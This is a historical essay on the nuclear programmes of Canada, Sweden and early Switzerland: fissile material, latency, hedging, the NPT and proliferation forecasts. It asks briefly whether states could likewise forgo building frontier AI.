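# Why Canada, Sweden and Switzerland did not build nuclear weapons, and what that suggests about states giving up frontier AI

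## What a country needed to build a bomb, and what "able to" meant

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A larger number, including Canada, Sweden and Switzerland, have had the means to build them but have not. Canada worked with the United States and Britain on the atomic project during the Second World War and came out of it with its own nuclear programme. Sweden, a neutral country, began preparing for a bomb in 1945. In *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, the historian Thomas Jonter (2010) concluded that by 1968 Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. Switzerland, also neutral, kept the option open until 1988.

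### Fissile material

The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Most of the rest was within reach of an industrial country by 1960. The British Labour MP Denis Healey wrote in his pamphlet *The Race Against the H-Bomb* (1960) that any country that could make a car and a wristwatch could do the engineering.

One way to get the material is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with less than one per cent of the lighter uranium-235 that a weapon requires, and an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235. Such plants were large, expensive and difficult. In 1963 France was having enough trouble with its own that American analysts thought it might turn to West German scientists for help.

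The other route runs through a reactor. While uranium fuel sits in a working reactor, some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium, whether the owner wants electricity, research or a bomb. A chemical separation plant (also called a reprocessing plant) can then extract the plutonium from the used fuel. A country could therefore get far along this route without declaring, or even deciding, what its programme was for. In a joint estimate of June 1963, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), the American intelligence agencies wrote that the plutonium route was scarcely distinguishable from a peaceful programme in its early stages. They counted more than a hundred reactors, most of them small research machines, running or under construction in countries without nuclear weapons.

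The type of reactor mattered because it determined who controlled the fuel. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water and needs enriched uranium, which in the 1950s and 1960s came mainly from the United States, subject to inspection. A heavy-water reactor uses water made with a heavier form of hydrogen and runs on natural uranium, so its owner needs no foreign enriched fuel. Italy had three large power reactors under construction in 1963. The CIA ruled out two of them as sources for a weapons programme because they could burn only enriched fuel, which Italy could get only under inspection. The third ran on natural uranium and could have supplied a weapons programme if Italy had imported the uranium.

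A country that used natural uranium could still depend on foreign suppliers. India had a research reactor, built with Canadian help, that could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. India would soon have its own uranium, but its heavy water came from the United States under terms that required inspection. India was finishing a heavy-water plant, and the American analysts estimated that in about two years it could replace the American water with its own and run the reactor without outside control.

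Cost estimates from the period suggest that getting the plutonium was the main difficulty. Healey took his figures from *The Nth Country Problem and Arms Control*, a study published in January 1960 by the National Planning Association, an American research body. It estimated that a technically advanced country with its uranium still in the ground could build its first two weapons for about $150 million. A country that already had the plutonium from its industrial reactors might do it for $10 million. On those figures, the plutonium accounted for more than nine-tenths of the cost, and a civilian power programme would already have paid for much of that.

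The CIA's estimate for a minimal effort was similar, at $140–180 million up to the first test and then $20–30 million annually to make one or two small weapons a year. A programme making 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600–700 million before the first test. Aircraft or missiles would cost extra. France had already spent $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme, at least two-thirds of it for military purposes.

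### Latency, hedging and the nuclear umbrella

Once many countries had reactors, "able to build a bomb" became a matter of degree. Nuclear latency is the ability to make a nuclear weapon within a known time, without having made one. Analysts measure it in years from a decision to build. In the U.S. Department of State's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), American analysts thought that Sweden could probably test a device by 1965 or 1966 if it decided to do so in 1963. In June 1963 the estimate was two to three years after a decision. By this measure, Sweden was as far from a bomb as before, because it had still not decided to build one.

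Hedging is a policy of deliberately keeping the ability to build a weapon while putting off the decision to build one. A country can have latency without hedging, because it wants nuclear power and has good engineers. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. In 1963 the CIA's analysts saw India improving its facilities and could say only that it was "possibly" doing so with a later decision in mind. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads work on nuclear weapons at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that about two dozen countries still keep some latency as a hedge.

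A country that had tested a device was also still far from having a useful nuclear force. Healey granted that Sweden might feel quite safe if it could destroy just one Soviet city, Leningrad, but he doubted that a small state could do even that. He cited Britain, which was developing a missile, Blue Streak, to get through Soviet defences. The British government's own defence paper for 1960 suggested that the missile would be obsolete before it entered service. A country could therefore be "able to" build a bomb and still reasonably conclude that it could not build a force that would protect it.

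A country might also already be under a nuclear umbrella, which is a nuclear-armed state's promise, stated or assumed, to defend another state with its nuclear weapons. The main one was American. According to Healey, the United States and its allies founded NATO in 1949 to put Western Europe under the protection of American atomic weapons, when the Soviet Union could not strike back at American territory. By the late 1950s it could, and in April 1959 the American Secretary of State, Christian Herter, told senators that he could not conceive of a president going to all-out nuclear war unless the United States itself faced devastation. Healey thought doubt about American protection was the main rational reason Britain and France were building their own nuclear forces, though he thought prestige mattered no less.

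A nuclear umbrella reduces a country's wish for a bomb without affecting its ability to build one. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) lists American security commitments among the main reasons why only nine states have the weapon although many have explored it. Canada, a founding member of NATO, had such a commitment in writing. Sweden and Switzerland belonged to no alliance, and any protection they had was assumed rather than written down.

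### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

No general rule forbade countries to build nuclear weapons until the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT. Sixty-two countries signed it on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (1968) lists both dates. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make, acquire or receive them. They also agree to safeguards, the inspections and accounting through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Members that had already tested nuclear weapons promise not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

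Safeguards existed before the NPT, but in 1963 the word usually meant an arrangement that let the country supplying fuel or heavy water inspect how the buyer used it. The NPT made safeguards a general duty. The Swiss government's *Nuclear non-proliferation* (2026) describes two layers in the present system. Under the basic agreement, which every member without nuclear weapons must conclude, inspectors verify the material and facilities that the state has declared. An additional protocol, which states may choose to accept, lets inspectors verify that the state has declared everything. The IAEA devised the protocol after the discovery in the 1990s that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme.

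The treaty does not prohibit latency. Under inspection, a member may enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, and so come very close to a weapon without a violation. Robichaud compares the NPT in its early years to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. In those years France and China, both nuclear-armed, were not members, and neither were several states with active weapons programmes, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

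### What people expected

Before the treaty, most people who studied the question thought that nearly every country able to make the bomb would do so. Healey made the best-known version of this prediction in March 1960, a month after France tested its first bomb. He wrote that every country with the physical means to build atomic weapons had so far given in to the "temptation" to do so. He expected each new nuclear power to alarm its enemies and make its friends envious, leading more countries to build bombs. He thought West Germany, Italy and Belgium might follow Britain and France, and Japan and India would have to follow China.

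Healey's rule rested on four countries, and it depended heavily on what counts as being able to build a bomb. Canada was an awkward case for it even then. The CIA judged in 1963 that Canada had long had everything a weapons programme required except a plutonium separation plant and research on weapon design, and that it had "remained out by choice". A country that does not want a bomb has little reason to build a separation plant. If countries without one are counted as unable, which would save Healey's rule, then hardly any country will count as having been able to build a bomb and chosen not to.

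On 12 February 1963, Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, sent President Kennedy a secret memorandum. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004), a review of the declassified record, reports that McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. More could follow soon afterwards, because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time.

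Five weeks later a reporter asked Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. He answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that without success there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could see a president in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapons. Kennedy was explaining why he was still negotiating, and the numbers were what he feared if the talks failed, though people often quote them as a prediction.

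The intelligence agencies' list followed in June and also had eight names. Lavoy, working from a copy in which the censors had blacked out the names, presumed that they were the same as McNamara's. The fuller text that the CIA released in 2026 has Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa. The agencies were listing countries with the physical and financial means to have weapons, and something to deliver them, within ten years, while McNamara was naming the countries he thought might go ahead. In the table of estimates that went with his forecast, Canada was closer to a first test than any country except China but had one of the lowest ratings for motivation. The table does not explain all his choices, because Australia and Switzerland have identical entries and only Australia made his list.

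| | Study cited by Healey, January 1960 | McNamara, February 1963, in Lavoy | CIA, June 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Able within five years | First test in 1–2 years; motivation "very low" | First test 1–2 years after a decision |
| Sweden | Able within five years | First test in 2–3 years; motivation "unclear" | First test 2–3 years after a decision |
| Switzerland | Able within five years | Time "unclear"; motivation "low" | Not among the eight |

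Of McNamara's eight, four went on to build weapons: China, Israel, India and South Africa, which later dismantled its six. Of the agencies' eight, only China, Israel and India did. In *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Moeed Yusuf surveyed such forecasts from the start of the Cold War onwards and found that they were persistently inaccurate and that most of the errors were pessimistic. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, attributes the errors to forecasters mistaking political barriers for technological ones.

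That is fair to Healey but less fair to the analysts of June 1963. They wrote that political determination would probably count for more than wealth or skill, and that only China had started a weapons programme. They expected Israel to try. They thought only time and "self-imposed restraints" stood in the way of the other six, and they attributed those restraints to opposition at home or abroad, cost, and the lack of a strong reason to build a bomb. They could not tell how long the restraints would last.

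Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date. Robichaud suggests that compute, the specialised chips and computing time needed to train and run such models, is the limiting factor for frontier AI, as fissile material was for the bomb. He adds that outsiders cannot easily tell whether compute is being used for good or ill. Could states capable of building frontier AI also agree not to build it, and would they do so for the same reasons as Canada, Sweden and Switzerland?

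## Canada, 1942–1946: work on the wartime bomb and no bomb of its own

Canada came into the atomic project because Britain needed somewhere to put a laboratory. In 1942 one group in Britain's own bomb programme, code-named Tube Alloys, was working at Cambridge on reactors that used heavy water. Two of its physicists, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, had fled France in 1940 ahead of the German army. They took almost all the world's heavy water with them, about 200 litres in 26 cans, according to Legion Magazine's *Entering The Nuclear Age*. German bombers could reach Cambridge, and most of Britain's industry was already committed to the war. The British offered to move the group to the United States, but the Americans refused.

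Canada had a little experience of its own in nuclear research. At the National Research Council in Ottawa, the physicist George Laurence had been trying since 1940 to start a chain reaction, in which uranium atoms that split cause others to split without outside help. He worked in his spare time, with ten tonnes of petroleum coke and 450 kilograms of uranium powder borrowed from a Canadian mining company, Eldorado. He did not succeed, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first such reaction on 2 December 1942.

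In June 1942 the British High Commissioner in Ottawa proposed a joint laboratory to C.D. Howe, the Minister of Munitions and Supply. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Canada*, Howe doubted that anyone would finish a full-scale reactor before the war ended, and worried that the work would cost millions and take scientists from other war projects. But he expected atomic energy to change the economy after the war and wanted Canadians to learn the field. He approved the laboratory on 17 August 1942, saying "Okay, let's go". The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012) treats his approval as Canada's formal entry into the nuclear age. Chalmers Jack Mackenzie, who ran the National Research Council, later gave much the same reason for taking part. He said Canada was for once getting in "on the ground floor"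 of a great technology, and he never expected the work to be ready in time for the war.

Britain gave Canada the part of its bomb programme that it could best spare. The historian Brian Villa studied American and British archives that had only recently opened for *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*. He found that British officials thought Halban's team had already done its most useful work for the bomb and would now drain scarce resources.

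### The American cut-off and the Quebec Agreement

The first scientists from England reached the Montreal laboratory in December 1942. Its task was to design a heavy-water reactor that would make plutonium, and it soon had more than three hundred staff, about half of them Canadian. Also in December 1942, an American panel advised President Roosevelt to restrict the exchange of atomic information with Britain. During 1943 the Americans stopped sending Montreal copies of their reports.

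One reason was that many of the senior scientists on the British side were refugees from occupied Europe, and American officials feared that Germany could put pressure on their relatives. Villa gives more weight to an earlier British snub. In the autumn of 1941, when Britain seemed to be ahead, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill about a joint project, and the Americans offered to pay for it. Churchill never answered the letter directly. By August 1942, when the British asked for a partnership, the Americans had decided they could manage alone.

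Canada produced much less uranium than the Belgian Congo or Colorado, but Canadian ministers thought their supply gave them something to bargain with. Howe told the Cabinet's War Committee in January 1944 that Canada was the world's main source. By Villa's count, up to December 1943 the Belgian Congo had produced 6,500 tons of high-grade ore and Colorado 2,000 tons of poorer ore, against 690 tons from Canada. Villa estimates that a complete stop to Canadian deliveries would have cut the American supply by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Mackenzie understood this better than Howe, his minister, and wrote in October 1945 that the Americans might have carried out their immediate plans without any Canadian material.

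Heavy water gave Canada no more leverage. A plant was being built at Trail, British Columbia, but the Americans had commissioned the design and were paying the construction cost of about $2.8 million. When the quarrel broke out, the British representative urged Canada to seize the plant. Howe looked into the idea and dropped it, presumably because Canada could not have made the Americans hand over the patents and procedures needed to run the plant.

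Villa disputes the account, common among earlier historians, of a ruthless American operation to corner Canadian materials while Howe ignored it. His evidence is fairly strong. Eldorado owed nearly $700,000 in 1939 and wanted every order it could get, and both Howe and Mackenzie had approved the arrangement at Trail before the Americans closed the contract. Villa also found that the Americans treated Canada more gently than they treated Britain. They let Montreal have the first year's heavy water from Trail, partly because they expected Canada to side with them on postwar control of atomic energy.

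Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec in August 1943. Villa reads the settlement as a trade. Churchill accepted American timing for the invasion of Normandy and gave up part of Britain's commercial rights in atomic energy, and in return Roosevelt took Britain and Canada on as junior partners. The two leaders signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August. It created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, on which Howe sat with three Americans and two Britons. It also required each signatory to get the other's consent before using the bomb against anyone. Canada hosted the conference but did not sign, so it had no such veto. The Canadian prime minister, William Lyon Mackenzie King, accepted this. He had already conceded the supreme direction of the war to the other two, as he put it in a diary entry that Wagner, in *CANADA AND THE ATOMIC BOMB*, quotes. (Wagner wrote his paper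 for a Canadian peace group, but he draws heavily on King's diary and on the Manhattan Project's in-house history.)

The reactor now went ahead. On 10 April 1944 Mackenzie sent Howe a proposal for a pilot plant in Canada that would cost about $8 million to build. He told Howe that a bomb "can and will be made", and that the process might change the world as much as the steam engine had. Two days later the War Committee approved up to $4 million for construction and $750,000 for running costs, and on 13 April the Combined Policy Committee agreed to the plan. King wrote in his diary that the process had "appalling possibilities of enormous destruction" and might also drive ships and replace electric power. General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, insisted that Halban and the other scientists who were not British subjects leave. The English physicist John Cockcroft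 took over, and that summer the government chose a site near Chalk River, on the Ottawa River about two hours west of the capital.

### Uranium, heavy water and a reactor

Eldorado had mined radium at Great Bear Lake, in the Northwest Territories, until competition from the Congo and the outbreak of war forced the mine to close in 1940. Uranium had been a by-product of little value. The mine reopened in 1942 to supply the bomb project. That year Howe tried to buy the company by quietly acquiring its shares. He failed, and expropriated it in January 1944.

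Canada's refinery probably mattered more to the bomb than its mine did. Eldorado's plant at Port Hope, on Lake Ontario, was the only one in North America able to process the rich Congo ore. When it took a trial lot of 100 tons in November 1942, it could make at most 30 tons of uranium oxide a month. Its capacity later grew to 150 tons a month. By the start of 1947, according to the Manhattan Project's figures, Port Hope had produced about 1,832 tons of uranium from African ore and about 847 tons of oxide from Canadian ore. Of all the uranium the project had bought by then, 72 per cent came from the Congo and 9 per cent from Canada.

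Dene men from Déline, an Indigenous community on Great Bear Lake, carried sacks of uranium ore to barges, which took it south on the first stage of a water route of some 3,400 kilometres to the railway. Wagner writes that nobody told the men about the dangers of radiation and that many later died of cancer. Some Dene believe that this uranium was in the Hiroshima bomb. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, Robert Bothwell, who wrote the history of Eldorado, disputes this because the ore was not pure enough.

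That argument, as the encyclopedia reports it, is weak, because ore had to be refined and enriched before it could go into a uranium bomb. A record of which batches went to the enrichment plants would settle the matter, but neither side in these accounts cites one. It is safer to say that the project used some Canadian uranium in experiments on the way to the bomb, including Fermi's reactor in Chicago, and that Canadian industry had a part in the bomb wherever the bomb's uranium came from, since Port Hope refined the Congo ore.

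The company at Trail made ammonia and already produced hydrogen by a method that suited heavy-water production. Its new plant started up in June 1943 and reached its target of 1,000 pounds a month in December 1944. The Americans planned to make plutonium in graphite reactors and wanted a second method, using heavy water, in case the first failed. The graphite reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, worked and produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

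The first Chalk River reactor, ZEEP (Zero Energy Experimental Pile), started on 5 September 1945, three days after Japan's formal surrender. Kowarski had built it as a test for a much larger machine, and it was the first reactor to run outside the United States.

### What Canada could have built in 1946

According to Legion Magazine, Canada ended the war with the world's second-largest nuclear infrastructure and was one of only three countries with the know-how to make atomic weapons. The claim about know-how is true only in a loose sense. The wartime record shows that Canada was well placed to start a weapons programme but still some years from a weapon.

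Canada had uranium and a refinery but no useful quantity of plutonium. A reactor makes plutonium in proportion to the energy it releases, and ZEEP released almost none. The larger reactor, NRX, would run at 20 million watts, but it did not start until 22 July 1947, although the planners had set its completion for February 1945. It cost more than $21 million to build. Canada also had no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, although the Montreal chemists had worked on the process with irradiated samples that the Americans sent them.

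The Canadian reactors also depended on American materials. The Manhattan Project lent the Canadians 5 tons of pure uranium metal and more than 19 tons of heavy water, about three years' output at Trail's best rate. It sold them another 10 tons of uranium in finished rods, of a purity nobody outside the United States could supply. The project was also losing skilled people. According to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, the Americans and the British were preparing within weeks of the war's end to abandon the Canadian project for their own military programmes.

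In June 1946 Howe, by then Minister of Reconstruction, told the House of Commons that Canada had "sufficient skill to design and produce the bomb if we wished to", according to the New Zealand newspaper the Press (*CANADA COULD MAKE BOMB*, 1946). He added that thirty men in the country could follow the whole process of atomic energy through. TIME's *THE DOMINION*, apparently an account of the same debate, reported that he also admitted no one in Canada knew how the United States made its bombs. He based his confidence on "the explosive material which we make in Canada", but Canada was making hardly any at the time.

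Britain is a rough guide to how long a Canadian bomb would have taken. It sent scientists to work on the bomb at Los Alamos and wanted a weapon of its own, but did not test one until 1952. Canada had less to start from in weapons work, so a Canadian bomb before about 1950 seems unlikely, even if the government had ordered one the day the war ended. In 1946 Canada had the beginnings of nuclear latency but could not yet build a bomb, so by Healey's rule it had not yet faced a temptation to resist.

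### A decision, or a path nobody proposed to leave

Accounts of Canadian policy often describe the renunciation of nuclear weapons as a single event. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission writes that Canada was the first country with significant nuclear capability to reject them. That description leaves open when Canada rejected them and who made the decision.

The most specific answer comes from *Canada and the Nuclear Arms Race* (Sisto, 1997), a master's thesis at McGill University, which relies on a report that Arthur Steiner wrote for an American government agency in 1977. According to Steiner, Canada gave up the bomb in "a conscious decision made after an extensive discussion of the issue" at a Cabinet meeting on 17 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima.

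Sisto then searched House of Commons debates, Defence Department papers, other government archives and the memoirs of senior officers for any later attempt to reopen the question, and found none. He describes the decision as one that the government "tacitly made" and the public accepted. This is hard to reconcile with the account of ministers discussing the matter at length and settling it. One possible explanation is that the Cabinet discussed atomic policy that day and nobody asked for a bomb. Only the Cabinet's own record could show whether that is right, and Sisto's only evidence for the meeting is Steiner's sentence.

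Howe's remarks in June 1946 suggest that Canada had not firmly decided against the bomb. After claiming that Canada's ordnance experts could make one, he told the House, according to TIME, that he very much doubted they would, but that it was "up to the military forces". Howe may have been speaking loosely. His theme that day was that Canada was not "subservient" to the United States, and claiming that Canada could make a bomb served that theme better than promising not to. Even so, if Cabinet had decided against the bomb seven months earlier, the minister in charge of atomic energy would probably have said so.

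Howe's practical choices were more consistent than his language. In August 1945, according to the Evening Post's *ATOMIC BLAST* (1945), he said that Canada could have had complete details of the bomb by asking but had decided not to, for security reasons. He thought it a good thing not to have too much information. By June 1946 the explanation had changed to Canada never asking for things it was likely to be refused. Either way, nobody in Ottawa was collecting what a weapons programme would need. In 1946 Howe also brought in a bill to put atomic research under a five-man civilian board, and Parliament passed the Atomic Energy Control Act that year. The bill was a plan for a research establishment, with a budget that TIME gave as $3.5 million a year. The CIA's later figure for a minimal weapons programme was at least $140 million before the first test, a difference far too large for inflation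 to explain.

Buckley (2000), in *Canada's Early Nuclear Policy: Fate, Chance, and Character*, warns against simple explanations of these years and stresses chance and personality. Several wartime events support this view. In October 1941 Roosevelt and his science adviser Vannevar Bush agreed that it would be best to do all the work on the bomb jointly in Canada. They proposed this to Britain first, but Britain did not pursue it, and the plants were built in Tennessee and Washington State. If Churchill had answered Roosevelt's letter, Canada might have come out of the war with enrichment plants and a weapons laboratory on its soil, and its government would have had to decide what to do with them. Instead, Canada received a heavy-water group that the British could spare and the Americans did not want, and the reactor the group designed was not ready until two years after the war.

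Character mattered as well, although it is harder to weigh. Different men in the posts held by Howe, Mackenzie and King might have asked for more. Howe and Mackenzie were interested in industry and science, and they got a laboratory that suited them. King was anxious about the bomb. Science for Peace, which published Wagner's paper, describes him in autumn 1945 considering whether to advocate sharing the secret with the Soviet Union. He feared that in a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, Canada "would be the battlefield".

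Chance cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans shut Britain out too, and it still went on to build a bomb. The two countries had different aims. Villa writes that by the summer of 1943 a British bomb after the war was an absolute priority for Churchill. Canada did not have to give up such an ambition, since nothing that Villa, Wagner or Sisto quotes from King, Howe or Mackenzie expresses a similar wish for a Canadian bomb.

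There is also little sign that moral objection held Canada back. The Montreal reactor was meant to make plutonium. *Canada and the First Atomic Bombs*, from the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, reproduces a statement of 6 August 1945 in which Howe expressed "a distinct pleasure" in announcing that Canadian scientists had played an intimate part in the work. The next day, newspapers quoted him on a pilot plant to investigate "one of the methods of making materials required for the atomic bomb". King wrote in his diary that it was fortunate the bomb had fallen on the Japanese and not on "the white races of Europe". The government later sold plutonium to the American weapons programme and accepted American warheads for its own forces, which is hard to reconcile with having given up the bomb on principle.

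The evidence therefore suggests that Canada more likely continued on a course that nobody proposed changing than made a decision not to build a bomb. The Cabinet may well have discussed the matter in November 1945, but if it did, it confirmed the course that Howe and Mackenzie had followed since 1942.

NATO did not exist until 1949 and the NPT did not open for signature until 1968, so neither a written alliance guarantee nor a treaty obligation can have kept Canada from building a bomb in 1945 or 1946. The Soviet Union had no bomb to deter until 1949. Canada did have an older American promise from August 1938, when Roosevelt told an audience in Kingston, Ontario, that the United States would not stand idly by if another empire threatened to dominate Canadian soil.

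## Sweden and Switzerland, 1945–1957: weapons research inside civilian nuclear programmes

Nobody had made Sweden or Switzerland a promise like the one Roosevelt made to Canada in 1938. Both had stayed neutral through the war, and soldiers in both countries quickly took an interest in the atomic bomb. On 15 August 1945, nine days after Hiroshima, Colonel Hans Frick wrote to Karl Kobelt, the minister in charge of the Swiss army, asking for an immediate study of how Switzerland could use the weapon in its defence. Cerutti's *Neutralité et sécurité* traces the Swiss project to that letter. On 17 August, the Swedish Supreme Commander's representative asked a research agency less than five months old to report what was known about the bomb.

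### FOA and AB Atomenergi

The agency was the Swedish National Defence Research Institute, known by its Swedish initials, FOA, which had taken over the work of three smaller military research bodies that April. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) reconstructs FOA's nuclear work from its declassified files. On the day of the request, the Supreme Commander also asked the government for research money without mentioning nuclear weapons, and parliament granted 1.6 million kronor. In its secret application for 1946/47, however, FOA called the bomb an urgent research task.

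Much of the early work concerned the effects of the bomb and protection against it. In December 1945, however, Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of FOA's chemistry department, proposed that Sweden build reactors for energy and take the plutonium as a by-product. The Americans had done the reverse, building reactors to make plutonium for bombs, with the prospect of nuclear power as a by-product. Swedish weapons plans followed Ljunggren's proposal from then on.

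Swedish politicians wanted nuclear power in any case. In 1947, on the advice of an expert committee, the government set up AB Atomenergi, a company it controlled, to develop nuclear power.

In February 1948 the Chief of the Defence Staff asked FOA how the armed forces might use nuclear energy, how long it would take and what it would cost. Within three months FOA advised making weapons from plutonium, because enriching uranium would be too complex and expensive. It proposed a large natural-uranium reactor that could supply five to ten weapons a year. The first would take about eight years, probably longer, and the programme would cost 450 million kronor, not counting the first three or four years of building up. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, describes FOA as optimistic, since Sweden had capable scientists and a lot of uranium, though in low-grade ore. His earlier study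 is more reserved about the figures, which FOA had to base on guesses about the secret American programme.

FOA and AB Atomenergi divided the work in an agreement of 28 December 1949. FOA would do the research that mattered for defence, and the company would develop industrial uses. They would share results in confidence, and in a serious military situation the company would make its resources available to FOA. Some of FOA's physicists moved to the company. According to Jonter, this meant in practice that FOA handled weapons research while the company would build the reactors and a plant to separate plutonium. If parliament ever chose to make a bomb, the civilian programme could supply the material.

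Swedes later argued about whether the civilian or the military side had been in charge. In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson claimed in the magazine Ny Teknik that a small circle had secretly steered the civilian programme towards a bomb. The government appointed Olof Forssberg, a Defence Department lawyer, to investigate. In 1987 he rejected Larsson's claim and called cooperation between the two sides natural for a country with so few specialists. Jonter mostly agrees with Forssberg about the early years.

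The best evidence for Larsson is that Sigvard Eklund, by then AB Atomenergi's head of research, carried out FOA's second weapons study in 1953. But the experts who reviewed it, all from the company or the government's atomic committee, wanted the uranium to meet civilian needs as well, and worried about what the rest of society would lose if so many scientists went into weapons work. Forssberg pointed out that the exercise ended in advice to postpone the weapons programme for a few years while work on nuclear energy continued, which is hard to explain if the military was in charge.

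The question of control mattered less in these years than the later quarrel suggests, because the civilian and military aims required the same uranium and the same kind of reactor. FOA could keep the option of a bomb open without asking parliament for a weapons budget. Parliament funded FOA generously at first, but the government refused FOA's request for more money in 1950/51, and in 1952/53 gave it an extra 500,000 kronor when it had asked for 2.4 million. FOA's physicists expected to do very little basic research on bomb design and to concentrate on protection. Jonter writes that until 1952 neither the government nor the armed forces had said that Sweden should have nuclear weapons. That year the head of the air force, Bengt Nordenskiöld, became the first senior officer to say so publicly.

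### Natural uranium and heavy water

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows down neutrons so the chain reaction can continue. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons, so light-water reactors need enriched uranium. Graphite and heavy water both work. FOA had planned on graphite in 1948, but by 1953 Eklund preferred heavy water, because a heavy-water reactor would need less nuclear material and waste fewer neutrons.

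The choice of natural uranium had more to do with politics. Enriched uranium came from the United States with conditions attached, and the Swedes thought they had little chance of importing even natural uranium for a weapons programme. They therefore wanted to be able to mine uranium, turn it into metal, make heavy water, build the reactors and separate the plutonium themselves.

Sweden's uranium was in shale, in low concentrations. AB Atomenergi planned to extract it at Kvarntorp in central Sweden, where another company was already getting oil from the shale. In May 1953 Eklund expected the first factory to produce five tonnes a year, and thought it could double that after a few years. He estimated that a programme making three to five weapons a year would need ten tonnes annually. In April 1954 Magnusson, who ran FOA's physics department, told the defence command that such a programme would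 need 35 to 40 tonnes a year, and 100 to 160 tonnes to start with. At five tonnes a year, the planned factory would have covered about a seventh of the annual requirement.

Norway was the obvious source of heavy water. It made seven tonnes a year, and Eklund thought it could make 15. He warned that nobody could guarantee the supply, and the experts who reviewed his study wanted Sweden to make its own. FOA found that production at Ljungaverk, in the north, would cost 1.5 million kronor a tonne, against one million for Norwegian heavy water. In 1954 Magnusson advised buying from Norway. The following year he asked whether Sweden could import uranium and heavy water from the United States without restrictions on their use. If not, he wrote, Sweden would quickly have to make them itself. Sweden planned a full-scale plant at Ljungaverk but never built it.

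Sweden was therefore still far from self-sufficient in the mid-1950s. The separation plant seemed the easiest part to plan. FOA's chemists sketched a plant to be built in a rock cavern and estimated that it would cost 22.8 million kronor, much less than the reactors.

### FOA's conclusion of 1955

Magnusson finished a third study in November 1955. A few months earlier, at an international conference in Geneva, the United States had released a great deal of previously secret information, which FOA used to reduce its estimate of the plutonium each weapon required. Magnusson calculated that to make three weapons a year, Sweden would have to invest 250 million kronor, spend another 30 million annually and employ 600 to 700 people. A plant using the most promising method of enriching uranium would cost only slightly more to build but twice as much to run. He expected the first weapons in eight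 to ten years, or perhaps two years sooner if Sweden hurried.

He also gave a reason for choosing plutonium that held even if Sweden never built a bomb. Most of the spending, the plants and the experience would be useful to the civilian programme, and Sweden could burn the plutonium as reactor fuel if it decided against weapons. He was describing hedging in the sense used earlier, in a form where the country would lose little by preparing and then not building a bomb.

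FOA's cost estimate of 250 million kronor was probably too low. It was about $48 million at the exchange rate of the time, roughly a third of the CIA's lowest figure in 1963 for a minimal programme up to its first test. Magnusson may have left out costs he expected the civilian programme to pay.

FOA concluded that Sweden could make a nuclear weapon if it had the plutonium. On this basis, Jonter dates Sweden's "latent capability" to 1955, two years earlier than the political scientist Stephen Meyer had put it in a standard work on proliferation. Jonter's date depends on generously counting a country as capable once it could start a weapons programme. Magnusson estimated that Sweden was at least six years from a weapon, and in Meyer's scheme even a state with no nuclear infrastructure would need no more than six. Jonter acknowledges the problem and replies that Sweden, with its advanced research,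 would have moved faster if it had put all its resources into the task. That may be true, but Sweden was still several years from a weapon in 1955.

Almost everything depended on the plutonium, and FOA's chemists had separated only small amounts in the laboratory. In November 1957, two years after the study, FOA asked the government for permission to obtain ten grams from abroad for research.

FOA's scientists nevertheless designed a programme to make 100 tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for use against an invading force. At the rate of three to five a year that Magnusson had costed, this would have taken 20 to 33 years. A programme of that size would have required larger or more plants than he had priced. Politicians were involved by then because the Supreme Commander had publicly supported Swedish nuclear weapons in 1954.

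### Scherrer's commission in Switzerland

The Swiss order was much more direct but produced much less research. On 5 November 1945 Kobelt called a conference in Bern that led to the Study Commission for Nuclear Energy, a group of scientists and army representatives. Paul Scherrer, a physicist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, chaired it. He already had some experience of secret matters. During the war he had invited the German physicist Werner Heisenberg to lecture in Zurich and introduced him to an American, connected with the wartime intelligence service, who had been assigned to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. This account comes from *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), which a government historian wrote after the Swiss president had ordered the army's files on the subject collected.

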